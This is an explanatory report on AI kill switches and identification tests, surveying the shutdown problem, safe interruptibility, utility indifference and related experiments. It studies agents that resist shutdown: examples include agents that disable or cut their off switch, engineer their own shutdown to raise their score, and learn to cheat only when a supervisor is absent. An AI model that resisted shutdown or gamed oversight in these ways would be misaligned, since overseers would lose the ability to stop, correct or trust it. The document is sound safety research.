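# Kill switches and shibboleths for AI systems: how they work and where they fail

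## What kill switches and shibboleths are, and what both must achieve

A kill switch for an AI system is any mechanism that lets an authorised person or device stop the system, wholly or in part. It may be a button, a command sent over a network, or a power cable that somebody unplugs. A shibboleth is a word, task or sign that shows which group a person or machine belongs to by how they respond to it. With AI, it is usually used to tell people from machines, or one company's model from another's. Both devices are much older than AI. This report covers them together because stopping a system requires knowing which system to stop, and because the system, or the computer that runs it, has to tell a real stop order from a forged one.

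### A red button and a river crossing

The emergency stop on a factory machine is a simple kill switch. When a worker sees a sleeve go into the rollers, they hit a button that cuts power to the motor. If the machine is heavy enough to coast, a brake engages too. The button stays down until someone twists or pulls it out, and the machine does not restart without a separate start command. Anyone within reach can press the button without a key or password, because a needless stop only delays production by a few minutes, while a missed one may leave someone without a hand. The button is on the machine it stops, so nobody has to work out which machine is at fault. Its presence does not change how the rollers turn.

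The word shibboleth comes from the Book of Judges. The men of Gilead had beaten the men of Ephraim and held the fords of the Jordan. They told any fugitive who asked to cross to say the word, which is Hebrew for an ear of grain and can also mean a rushing stream, according to The New Shibboleth Project, which studies the signs readers use to try to recognise machine-written text. The test was only of pronunciation. An Ephraimite said "sibboleth", because he "could not frame to pronounce it right" (Judges 12:6), and the Gileadites killed him.

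The word "shibboleth" was useful because one side could say it easily and the other could not learn to say it in the time available. The computer scientist Moni Naor asked for the same imbalance in 1996, when he proposed a test for visitors to web services. *Humanity Verification* (2022), a history of such tests by the vendor hCaptcha, reprints the passage in which he asks for problems that people find easy and that the best known programs fail a fair share of the time. A problem that meets this requirement can stop meeting it as the best known programs change.

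### The chain that a stop depends on

For a kill switch to work, a person or monitoring device has to notice the danger, identify the system responsible, and give an order that the system or the machines running it will accept. The order then has to take effect, and the system has to stay halted. A factory's emergency stop button combines nearly all of these steps in one piece of hardware, whereas for an AI system each step has to be worked out separately.

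A wholesaler lets an AI system buy its stock, and one night the purchases triple. A clerk has to notice this and judge whether it is a fault or a good bargain. She also has to find out whether the orders came from a colleague, the firm's own system, a second copy that someone started for a trial and forgot, or an outsider's program using a stolen login. If it is the firm's own system, she sends a stop order, and whatever receives the order has to check that the sender is authorized to give it. Without that check, any stranger could shut down the firm's buying, and a forged order to resume could undo a genuine stop. The halt must then reach everything the system has started, including helper programs and purchases already in the queue. Many servers automatically restart crashed programs, so they must also be prevented from restarting a system that was stopped deliberately.

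Two of these links, identification and authentication, are shibboleth problems. Identification means determining which system is acting, or whether a person is. In authentication, the machine tests the clerk by checking the order, as the Gileadites tested people at the ford. Even a well-built switch is useless if either link fails.

*Human Control* (2023) formalizes the difference between obeying a shutdown order and actually stopping. In its model, a shutdown problem contains the path D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U. The AI system makes a decision (D₁), the human responds (H), and the system then decides whether to obey (D₂). S is whether the system and any subagents, meaning helpers under its direction, have shut down. U measures how well things turn out for the human. An AI system can therefore choose to obey at D₂ and still leave a subagent running at S.

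Small weaknesses add up along a chain. If each of the five links holds 95% of the time and they fail independently, the whole chain holds about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

### Two kinds of error, and two kinds of failure

Any check can fail by false acceptance, which means letting through what it should refuse, or by false rejection, which means refusing what it should let through. At the Jordan, an Ephraimite who had grown up among Gileadites and could pronounce the *sh* would have been falsely accepted, and a Gileadite with a lisp would have been falsely rejected. With stop orders, false acceptance means that the system obeys a forged order, and false rejection means that it ignores a genuine one. A designer can usually reduce one kind of error only by allowing more of the other. The factory button is an extreme case, since it accepts every press, including accidental ones, so that it never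 refuses a genuine one.

A test with low error rates can still do harm when one group is rare. Suppose a service has 10,000 accounts, of which AI systems run 100 and people run the rest. If a test misclassifies 5 per cent of the AI accounts and 1 per cent of the human accounts, it flags 95 AI accounts and 99 human ones, so a kill switch triggered by that test would cut off more people than AI systems.

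Simple reliability calculations assume that errors occur at a steady rate, which is reasonable for ordinary faults. A worn relay is as likely to stick during an inspection as on any other day. If two relays in series each stick once in a thousand presses, for unrelated reasons, both will stick together about once in a million. Engineers can therefore measure the failure rate by testing and reduce it by adding spares. These methods can't safely be relied on for a system that can predict what a test looks for or what a switch will do, and adjust its behaviour to suit. Such a system may behave well only during the inspection. It needs only one weakness to exploit, and a second safeguard with the same weakness adds no protection.

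*The Off Switch*, a set of lecture slides by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, makes much the same distinction. It classes the expense of turning an agent off and the difficulty of judging whether a shutdown is necessary as "ordinary" engineering challenges. The "extraordinary" challenge is an agent that acts to prevent or subvert its own shutdown.

The philosopher Thornley (2024) contrasts two agents in *The shutdown problem*. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, does not know that people could shut it down and cannot prevent it, so whether it stops depends only on them. Thornley's imaginary Robot has a goal, knows about the off switch, and can interfere, so whether it stops depends partly on Robot itself. Readers who object to saying that machines "know" and "want" can take this to mean that Robot acts as if it did; whoever holds the switch faces the same difficulty.

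### Why an agent might resist, and why it might not

An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Its policy is the rule by which it picks the next action from what it has seen so far. Reward is a number the agent receives for its behaviour, usually in training, and training adjusts the policy to increase it. A utility function assigns scores to outcomes, and an idealised agent picks the action with the highest expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. A trained agent can pursue something other than what training rewarded. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that learned in training to open chests with keys, but collected keys and ignored the chests when it was somewhere with plenty of keys.

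Stephen Omohundro made the classic argument that an AI would resist being switched off. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) begins with a robot whose goal, playing chess, looks harmless. He explained in the transcript of his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that a robot plays no more games once it is switched off, so any action that lets this happen ranks very low by the robot's own scoring.

An example with invented numbers shows that the argument rests on few assumptions. The robot's utility is the number of games it wins. It will win 10 games if left running, but there is a 50% chance that its owner switches it off before the first game. Blocking the switch would take the time of one game.

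- Leave the switch alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5
- Block the switch: 10 − 1 = 9

The robot blocks the switch even though its calculation gives survival no value of its own. A robot that fetched coffee or sorted post would do the same. Omohundro (2016) grants in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that the argument fails for "perverse" goals such as turning oneself off, but he thinks such goals are irrelevant to most real systems.

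The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the point into a general thesis, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The first he discusses is self-preservation. An agent that places no value on its own survival would still have a reason to stay around, "to some degree" and under a fairly wide range of conditions, if its goal reaches into the future. Bostrom also notes that software can copy itself exactly, so the survival of one particular copy may matter little to it as long as something with the same goals carries on. A kill switch that ends one process might therefore meet no resistance and still achieve nothing.

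Omohundro expects self-improving AI systems to come to behave like maximisers of expected utility. He relies on a theorem from economics that an agent that does not behave this way is open to exploitation. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting fuel. Bostrom is less sure that such systems will remove all their inconsistencies, since an agent that expects to meet no exploiters loses little by keeping some of them.

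Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts for the sake of argument that artificial agents maximise goals, but disputes Bostrom's inference that because staying on would be *useful* to agents, they are *likely* to pursue it. Money would be useful for many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent may likewise have several goals, and Thorstad points out that respect for human preferences could be one of them. Staying on could therefore serve one goal without serving the whole set.

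Suppose the chess robot has a second goal, so that it loses *p* points if it defies its owner. Blocking the switch now scores 9 − *p* against 5 for leaving it alone, so the robot leaves it alone whenever *p* is greater than 4. With 1,000 games ahead instead of 10, the comparison becomes 999 − *p* against 500, and *p* must exceed 499. Whether an agent blocks its switch therefore depends on which goals it has and how heavily each one weighs, and the convergence thesis specifies neither.

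Thorstad also objects that people who use the argument to show that AI threatens human extinction need agents to resist shutdown even when continuing would be catastrophic. A catastrophe would badly set back many goals, so this claim needs stronger premises than the claim that agents resist shutdown in general. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* partly supports each side. It finds that even if an agent's desires are chosen at random, pursuing them rationally biases the agent towards preserving those desires, as Bostrom conjectured, and towards choices that leave less to chance, though a bias is much weaker than a near-universal tendency.

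I think Thorstad is right about the missing premises, but their absence matters more for estimating the odds of extinction than for building a switch. Omohundro defined his drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves room for agents whose designers have counteracted them. Thorstad also doubts that critics will dispute that some leading systems already resist shutdown in some situations. A builder needs to know whether a particular agent will resist, and can't learn that from a general argument about most goals.

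### The shutdown problem

Thornley states the builder's task in three parts. The shutdown problem is the problem of designing an agent that:

1. shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button;
2. does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button;
3. otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Without the third part the problem is trivial, since a machine that never does anything meets the other two. The second part is needed because an agent that obeys the button could still prevent anyone from pressing it. The word "cause" rules out the opposite problem, an agent that scores better when it is off and so presses the button itself or provokes somebody into pressing it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) has the same three parts in nearly the same form. Thorstad drops "cause" from his version because he sees nothing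 wrong with an agent that encourages its own shutdown when its actions would lead to disaster. He also refers to a shutdown request where Thornley refers to a button.

Researchers also use a broader term, "corrigible". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote a definition in which a corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair a broken shutdown button or at least report it, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it builds new subsystems.

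The shutdown problem covers only some of the steps needed to stop a dangerous AI system. It begins once a person has noticed the danger, knows which agent is responsible and has a button to press. The formal designs start at the same point, whether they keep a learning agent from learning from its interruptions, make it indifferent to the button, or leave it uncertain about what its owner wants.

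## Interruptions that a learning agent does not learn to avoid

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) uses the example of a warehouse robot to show how a kill switch can distort what a machine learns. The robot can sort boxes indoors or go outside and carry boxes in. Its owner cares more about the boxes outside, so the robot gets a reward of 1 for each box it carries in and 0.6 for each one it sorts. It rains half the time. When rain catches the robot outside, someone shuts it down and carries it indoors, and it gets no reward for the trip. If the two jobs take equally long, these interruptions reduce the average reward for a trip outside to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Sorting still earns 0.6, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

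The person with the switch only wanted to keep the robot dry, but the learning algorithm treats each shutdown as evidence that outdoor work earns less reward. A robot that learns to stay indoors does little harm, but the same process could teach it worse habits. If it happens to block the way to the button during one run, that run lasts longer and earns more reward, so the algorithm makes blocking more likely next time. The robot could also learn to seek interruptions, for example if being carried indoors saved it a slow journey. An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions teach it neither to avoid them nor to seek them.

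*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* shows with a small example that deleting interrupted runs from the training data, an obvious remedy, can introduce a bias of its own. Suppose a cliff path gives a reward of 1 on half of all runs and ends in a fall, with a reward of 0, on the other half. The road always gives 0.6, so it is better on average. If an operator grabs the robot before every fall and then deletes the run, the cliff path gives a reward of 1 in every remaining run and appears better than the road.

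### Treating an interruption as the agent's own action

Orseau and Armstrong leave the data alone and change the description of what happened. Their interruption scheme has three parts. A function I looks at the history so far and returns a number from 0 to 1 for whether the agent should stop now, for instance because it is at the edge of a cliff or because an operator has sent a signal. An interruption policy lays down what the agent does when interrupted, such as stepping back or freezing. The third part, θ, is a number from 0 to 1 that caps how often the agent responds. At each step the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ·I(history), and otherwise follows its own policy. The chance that it takes action *a* after history *h* is therefore:

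θ·I(h)·πᵢₙₜ(a | h) + (1 − θ·I(h))·π(a | h)

where π is the agent's own policy and πᵢₙₜ the interruption policy. If somebody is pressing the button, so that I = 1, and θ is 0.9, the agent obeys nine times in ten.

θ and I do not measure how likely a person is to press the button. They describe what the agent does once somebody has pressed it, or has sent a digitally signed message, and so they belong to the agent and not to the world around it. In the warehouse, the learning algorithm counted the shutdown as part of the weather: going outside led to a dead stop half the time. Under the new description, going outside leads where it always led, and the robot merely took a different action once it got there. The record of an interrupted run then looks like the record of a robot that turned back by itself, and contains nothing false about what carrying a box is worth.

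θ has to stay below 1 because an agent learns what an action is worth by trying it. If the operator stopped the robot every single time it reached a certain corridor, it would never find out what lay beyond. So the agent must occasionally carry on regardless, and θ must rise towards 1 slowly enough to leave room for this exploration. One schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient is θ = 1 − c/√n, where n counts the visits to a given state and c is a constant of at most 1. With c = 1, θ reaches 0.9 after 100 visits and 0.99 after 10,000. Another is 1 − c/log t, which after a million steps has only reached about 0.93.

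If θ, the probability that the agent obeys an interruption signal, is 0.93, the agent ignores about one signal in fourteen. That would be unacceptable in a factory's emergency stop. Repeating the signal helps because the agent's response is drawn at random again at every step, so the chance that it ignores the signal twice in a row is about 0.5 per cent. The schedules for raising θ are also pessimistic, since they allow for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ can rise faster without losing the guarantee.

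### What counts as safely interruptible

The definition uses a hypothetical case in which the agent runs with interruptions up to time t and without them afterwards. It compares the most reward that any policy could collect from then on with the reward that the agent's own policy would collect. An agent is safely interruptible if the gap between them shrinks to zero as t grows. This has to hold for every rule about when to interrupt and every interruption policy, under some schedule on which θ tends to 1. A weaker version requires only that the gap, averaged over time, shrinks to zero.

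This standard differs from maximizing reward while the interruptions continue. Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the difference with a two-state world. Action *a* gives a reward of 1 in either state, and in the first state it also moves the agent to the second. Action *b* in the first state gives a reward of 0.9 and leaves the agent there. Interruptions happen only in the second state, where they force the agent to take *b*, which gives no reward there. The discount factor is 0.5, so each step of delay halves the value of a reward.

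- Always choosing *a*, without interruptions: 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2
- Always choosing *a*, with interruptions at least half the time: at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75
- Staying in the first state and choosing *b*: 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + … = 1.8

The middle figure includes only one possible interruption, on the second step, and the full reward for everything afterwards (0.5), as if no more interruptions occurred. Even so, 1.75 is less than 1.8, so an agent that maximises the reward it actually receives will stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it. This agent is not safely interruptible under the definition, because if the interruptions stopped, it would go on collecting 1.8 when 2 was available, and the gap of 0.2 would never close. The safely interruptible agent keeps entering the second state and earns less for as long as the interruptions last.

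### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms for learning by trial and error. Both keep a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step they move the old estimate part of the way, by a fraction α, towards a target:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × target

They differ only in the target. Here r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor, and s′ is the state the agent has reached.

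- Q-learning: target = r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) of any action a′
- Sarsa: target = r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next

Suppose the estimates for the second state of the two-state world have settled at their uninterrupted values, which are 2 for *a* and 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 for *b*. The agent chooses *a* in the first state, receives 1 and arrives in the second, where it may be interrupted.

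| Algorithm | Target if not interrupted | Target if interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |
| Sarsa | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 |
| Safe Sarsa | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |

Q-learning updates its estimates using the value of the best available next action, whatever the agent actually does next, so interruptions don't affect them. Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent was forced to take. With interruptions half the time, its targets for *a* average 1.75, while *b* in the first state appears to be worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so the agent switches to *b*. The estimate for *b* then falls to 1.8 because the next action is no longer worth 2, but the estimate for *a* stays below that, and the agent permanently avoids interruption.

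Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa with one change. Their version, Safe Sarsa, computes the target using a next action drawn from the agent's own policy, even when an interruption made the agent take a different action. Ignoring occasional exploratory actions, this gives the last row of the table.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible, and that Sarsa is not even weakly safely interruptible. The proofs require a finite world in which every state is reachable from every other, bounded rewards, a learning rate α that shrinks suitably, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often.

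They also go well beyond small tables. They take an idealised agent that no computer could run, which learns to act optimally in any deterministic world that a computer could simulate. They adjust its exploration schedule and prove it safely interruptible in the weaker sense. They present this as a counterexample to the worry, which they trace to Omohundro and Bostrom, that a superintelligent agent may resist being shut down. The proof refutes the claim that great intelligence alone makes an agent resist. However, Omohundro's chess robot chose its actions by counting the games it would lose if switched off, while the idealised agent plans as if there were no switch. The theorem applies to agents whose builders managed to leave that loss out of the calculation.

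### Several learners at once

Methods that make a single agent safely interruptible can fail when several agents learn together. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Adam rides in front and often takes over to brake. Bob, behind him, never intervenes. Both cars are rewarded for reaching their destinations quickly and penalized slightly for driving too close to the vehicle ahead. Adam does not dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him, so Bob's car learns to tailgate, accepting the small penalty because both cars then go faster. Adam's controls still work, but when it snows he is afraid to use them. Giving each car an algorithm that is safe for a single agent would not prevent this, because Bob's car learns from Adam's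 interruptions.

The original definition relies on each agent approaching an optimal policy. With several learners, such a policy may not exist, because the best policy for one depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore propose a more local definition, which requires that every agent keep exploring and that its update rule, given the current state, actions and estimates, not depend on θ. Agents that can see what all the others did meet this definition with an update rule like that of Q-learning.

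Agents that see only their own actions do not meet this condition, even in a very simple game. Two agents each choose 0 or 1 and score a point if they match. Interruptions push the first towards 0 and the second towards 1. If the second agent favours 1 and chooses at random a tenth of the time, it plays 0 on 5 per cent of rounds without interruptions, but on only 0.5 per cent when the interruption probability θ is 0.9. The first agent then earns a tenth as much on average from playing 0, and it cannot tell why because it does not see the second agent's actions.

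The repair is to send every agent a signal whenever any of them has been interrupted, and to have all of them discard that step. A similar deletion made the cliff path seem safe, but El Mhamdi and colleagues show that their version avoids this problem because the interruption depends only on the situation and the chosen action, not on how the action turned out. An operator who waits to see whether things are going badly before interrupting would break that assumption.

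Discarding steps also loses more data as the group grows. If each of ten agents is independently interrupted on a tenth of the steps, only 35 per cent of the steps remain (0.9¹⁰). The proofs cover only estimates stored in tables, and El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a neural network might learn too much from the states into which interruptions push the agents.

### Moving the robot into a simulation

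*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) proposes hiding the interruption from the robot without changing its learning rule. Pressing the button switches the robot's sensors and motors to a simulation of the same task. The operator steers the real machine to safety while the learning algorithm continues to collect simulated reward. Because the robot loses no reward, it has no incentive to learn to avoid the button.

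One test of this used a small grid. A robot scores 10 points for each step it spends on a work cell and loses 1 for each step anywhere else. Training lasts 10,000 runs of 1,000 steps each. A simulated person walks past a button and sometimes presses it, which sends the robot off in a random direction. The robot can go to the button and disable it.

| Set-up | Score | Does the robot disable the button? |
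|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Ordinary button during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Button that switches to the simulation | 9,967 | No |

In the last case the score includes reward for work that never happened, since the real robot spent 263 steps away from its cell.

Switching back from the simulation was the difficult part. If the robot just regains control of its body, it is far from its work and loses points on the way back. Riedl and Harrison therefore temporarily run two copies. One, with learning turned off, drives the real body back to the work cell, while the other keeps learning in the simulation until the first arrives. When they left this step out, the robot scored 9,758 and still did not disable the button. But in a variant with the button moved and the penalty for other cells set to zero, it disabled the button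 every time. With the full procedure, it did not disable the button even in this variant.

Riedl and Harrison offer no proof, and say that their method gives no guarantee once an agent can inspect and modify the code that reroutes its senses. The method also needs a simulation that the robot cannot tell from the world, which is easy to build for a grid but hard for a street. Orseau and Armstrong's method has the advantage of hiding nothing from the agent. Even if a cleverer agent learned that Q-learning ignores interruptions, Q-learning would still update its table in the same way.

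### Which algorithms ignore an override

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, introduced a standard test for this kind of learning. It is an off-switch puzzle, one of a set of small grids that each have a performance score the agent never sees. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct route to the goal takes 8 steps and scores 42, but crosses a tile that freezes the agent in half of all runs. A 12-step detour scores 38 and presses a button that disables the tile. If a frozen run counts as 0, the direct route averages 21, so an agent that counts interrupted runs has a strong reason to take the detour. Neither of the two deep learning agents that Leike and colleagues tested solved the whole set of puzzles satisfactorily.

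They also saw Q-learning ignore interruptions while Sarsa took account of them. They suspected this was because Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning it learns about the best policy while following another, whereas Sarsa is "on-policy" and learns about the policy it follows. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that the difference depends instead on the quantity the algorithm optimises, and in particular on whether overridden actions enter into it. The paper studies agents whose chosen action may differ from the one carried out, and compares Q-learning with three on-policy methods: Virtual Sarsa, which works like Safe Sarsa; Empirical Sarsa, which is the ordinary kind; and evolution strategies, which try many variations of a policy and keep whatever earns the most in total. Virtual Sarsa ignores overrides just as Q-learning does, even though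 it is on-policy.

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt ran three tests. The first was the off-switch puzzle, with the layout changed so that an interruption does not depend on what happened earlier (an appendix explains the change). In the second, a bottle of whisky gives the agent a small reward and then makes it stagger at random. The third imitates oversight. The agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, and in both places cheating earns one point more than honest work. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would cheat there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

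| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? | Under oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Cheats in both places and gets caught |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Cheats in both places and gets caught |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Retreats to the simulation and cheats there |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Works honestly in the simulation, cheats in reality |

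The oversight results were the same in all 100 training runs. Evolution strategies earned the full 3 points by behaving well only where the supervisor looked, although it had no model of the supervisor and learned only from total reward. Q-learning did badly by its own measure, but Langlois and Everitt say it is arguably the better agent because its failure shows the supervisor that the reward is wrong. They also mention an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a filter on its actions.

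The whisky column shows the drawback of ignoring overrides. An agent that doesn't account for an operator's overrides also doesn't account for the effects of whisky or of damage to its own motors. A designer can sometimes get both right by recording the whisky's effect as something the world did and the operator's as something the agent did, but the designer must know in advance which interference to record in which way.

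### The conditions behind the guarantee

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has written a correct reward function, in which case an interruption is a temporary disturbance that the agent should forget. But people mostly use a kill switch because they have just discovered something wrong with the agent's goals. A safely interruptible robot with a bad reward function returns to the same bad behaviour as soon as the interruption ends, however many times it has been interrupted. The operator can still stop the robot, but has to keep stopping it until someone corrects the reward function.

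Endless exploration is harder to achieve outside a computer. A robot that must try every action in every state infinitely often has to step off the cliff, and because every state must be reachable from every other, it must also be able to climb back up. The guarantee also holds only in the limit. It sets no bound on how long the bias will take to fall below a given size, whereas an operator needs the button to work immediately.

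The definition also does not protect the button itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) described the work as a new approach to corrigibility. Unlike a corrigible agent, a safely interruptible one has no reason to repair or report a broken button, and it will drive over the button's cable if that is the shortest way to its goal.

The theorems remove a bias that builds up through interruptions during training. Their largest gap concerns systems that do not need experience to learn about their off switch. Thornley's Robot, for example, could work out from general knowledge that blocking its switch would benefit it, before anybody had pressed it. Protecting the updates would help with this only if the system also planned as though the switch did not exist. The idealised agent does so by construction, but nobody can yet make a large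 neural network do so by changing one term in a formula.

### Language models trained by reward

Language models learn about off switches from ordinary text long before any reinforcement learning. Many developers then use reinforcement learning to improve them as agents, and the usual methods are more like evolution strategies than Q-learning. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, for example, the model attempts the same task several times, and training raises the probability of the steps in attempts that scored above the group's average. The method keeps no table of estimates in which a designer could replace the forced action with the intended one.

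Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task. An overseer stops three, which earn 0, and the other five earn 1 point each. The average is 0.625, so each stopped attempt is 0.625 below average and each finished one is 0.375 above. Training then favours whatever was more common in the finished attempts, including any step that made a stop less likely. Leaving out the stopped attempts brings back the cliff path problem. This is inferred from how the method works, not measured, but it agrees with Langlois and Everitt's finding that methods which maximise total reward take account of interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong had already said it was unclear whether methods that search directly for a policy could easily be made safe.

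In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four language models on a text version of the off-switch puzzle, with no further training. The models received the grid, their own symbol and the list of possible moves, but were not told the goal or the rewards. On the hidden safety score, where the maximum is about 40, Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 41.3, GPT-5-mini −17.8 and GPT-4.1-mini −45.9. Qwen3's reasoning shows that it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect, walked straight into it, and concluded when the run stopped that it must have picked the object up. GPT-4.1-mini's average, in runs of at most 50 steps, suggests that it mostly wandered until time ran out. Neither of these two scores reveals much about how the model treats off switches.

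Çağatan and Zhao also used Group Relative Policy Optimization to train smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four other puzzles rather than this one. In one, the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only while a supervisor is present. The models learned to take it when the supervisor was away, and at the largest size the visible reward reached about 40 while the hidden safety score reached about 25. Prompts that urged the model to explore delayed this but did not prevent it. The models found a rewarding shortcut so early that they never tried the safe route, whereas the theorems about Q-learning rely on an agent that tries everything.

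Researchers also use "interruptible" for a different property of language models. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) measures how accurate a model's answers remain when its reasoning is cut short or its task changes midway. Performance fell by up to 60 per cent when the change came late. A model could do well on this measure and still learn to avoid being stopped.

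## Agents that do not care whether they are switched off

Another group of designs changes the agent's goals instead of its learning rule. The agent may have full information about its off switch, but a shutdown does not lower its score under those goals, so it has no reason to try to avoid being stopped.

### Compensating the agent for a stop

Stuart Armstrong proposed a design called utility indifference. He examined it with Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Corrigibility* (2015), the paper that introduced the shutdown problem. Thornley describes the main part of the design as a correcting term in the agent's utility function, which varies so that the agent is always indifferent to whether the shutdown button is pressed.

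In a simple version, the designer writes two scores. R measures how well things go if the agent runs on, and S measures how well it shuts down. If *a* stands for whatever the agent does before anyone can press the button, its utility is:

- if nobody presses the button: R
- if somebody presses it: S + c(a)

The correcting term c(a) makes up the difference between the two expected scores:

c(a) = E[R | a, no press] − E[S | a, press]

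Suppose the chess robot expects 10 points if it runs on and 0 if it stops. The correcting term is then 10 − 0 = 10. If the chance of a press is *p*, the robot's expected score is:

(1 − p) × 10 + p × (0 + 10) = 10

The chance that somebody presses the switch no longer affects the robot's score. Without the correction, the robot scored 5 for leaving the switch alone and 9 for blocking it, since blocking took the time of one game. With the correction, leaving the switch alone scores 10 and blocking it still scores 9. Provoking somebody into pressing it would also take time and gain nothing. Once somebody has pressed it, c(a) is fixed, so the robot can raise its score only by doing well on S, which means shutting down. The design does not rely on secrecy, because a robot that knew the formula would get the same result.

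Soares and colleagues themselves found several ways such agents fail to be shutdownable. One is that the agent has no reason to keep the button working. If the cable frays and mending it takes as long as one game, the robot scores 9 by mending it and 10 by ignoring it. If the cable is in the robot's way and cutting it saves half a game's time, the robot scores 10.5 by cutting it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* sets a stricter standard, under which blocking a shutdown order must always be worse for the agent than some alternative, whereas indifference only ensures that blocking is no better.

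The same gap affects any helpers the agent builds, because the agent gains nothing by giving them working off switches. *Human Control* counts a shutdown problem as solved only if the human's expected utility is not negative. An agent can fail that test if it stops promptly but its helper keeps doing damage.

The correction also removes any reason to prepare for a safe shutdown before the button is pressed. Suppose a kitchen robot scores 0 for stopping with its hands empty and −100 for stopping while it holds a pan of hot oil. The correcting term rises from 10 to 110 in the second case, so the total is 10 either way. The robot therefore has no reason to stay near a surface where it could put the pan down. It has a reason to shut down safely only after the press, when it may be too late.

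The other fault comes from the condition "no press". Suppose the chess robot wins 10 games on days with weak opponents and 2 on days with strong ones, and the two kinds of day are equally common, so it averages 6. If it can get its owner to press the button on every day with strong opponents, it averages 10 on the remaining days, and the correction raises its score on the other days to 10 as well. The robot therefore raises its average score from 6 to 10 by getting itself switched off. A designer can prevent this by basing the correction on what the robot would have won that day without a press, but this requires a reliable model of something that did not happen.

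### Thornley's theorem

Thornley's 2024 theorem covers many agents besides those that maximise a utility function. In the theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. In an invented example, the chance of a press is 50 per cent if the agent leaves the button alone, 10 per cent if it tries to prevent a press and 90 per cent if it tries to cause one. The choice affects nothing else, so the agent gives up nothing by tampering with the button.

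The theorem has six conditions. An "outcome" here can itself be a gamble, such as an even chance of winning two games or ten.

1. The agent's preference between two outcomes does not depend on what else is on offer.
2. The agent thinks at least one step ahead and judges each action by what it predicts will follow.
3. The agent does not mind having tampered with the button. Two histories that differ only in whether it tried to do so are equally good to it.
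4. Moving probability between equally good outcomes makes no difference to the agent.
5. If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
6. The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y.

An agent that meets these conditions will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects without a press. If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably try to cause a press.

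In the proof, the agent does not mind having tampered with the button, so its choice of action does not change how good it considers running on or stopping to be. The actions differ only in the odds of each outcome. Prevention gives a 90 per cent chance of running on, compared with 50 per cent for leaving the button alone and 10 per cent for causing a press. An agent that prefers running on, even very slightly, will therefore choose prevention.

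A designer can be sure that an agent will leave the button alone only if they are sure that it breaks at least one of the conditions. Thornley examines each condition and finds none that a useful agent could clearly break in a way that would clearly help. For example, an agent could break one by being unable to think one step ahead, but it would then be of little use. Armstrong's agents break the condition about which other options are available, an approach that Thornley considers promising despite the failures that the 2015 paper found.

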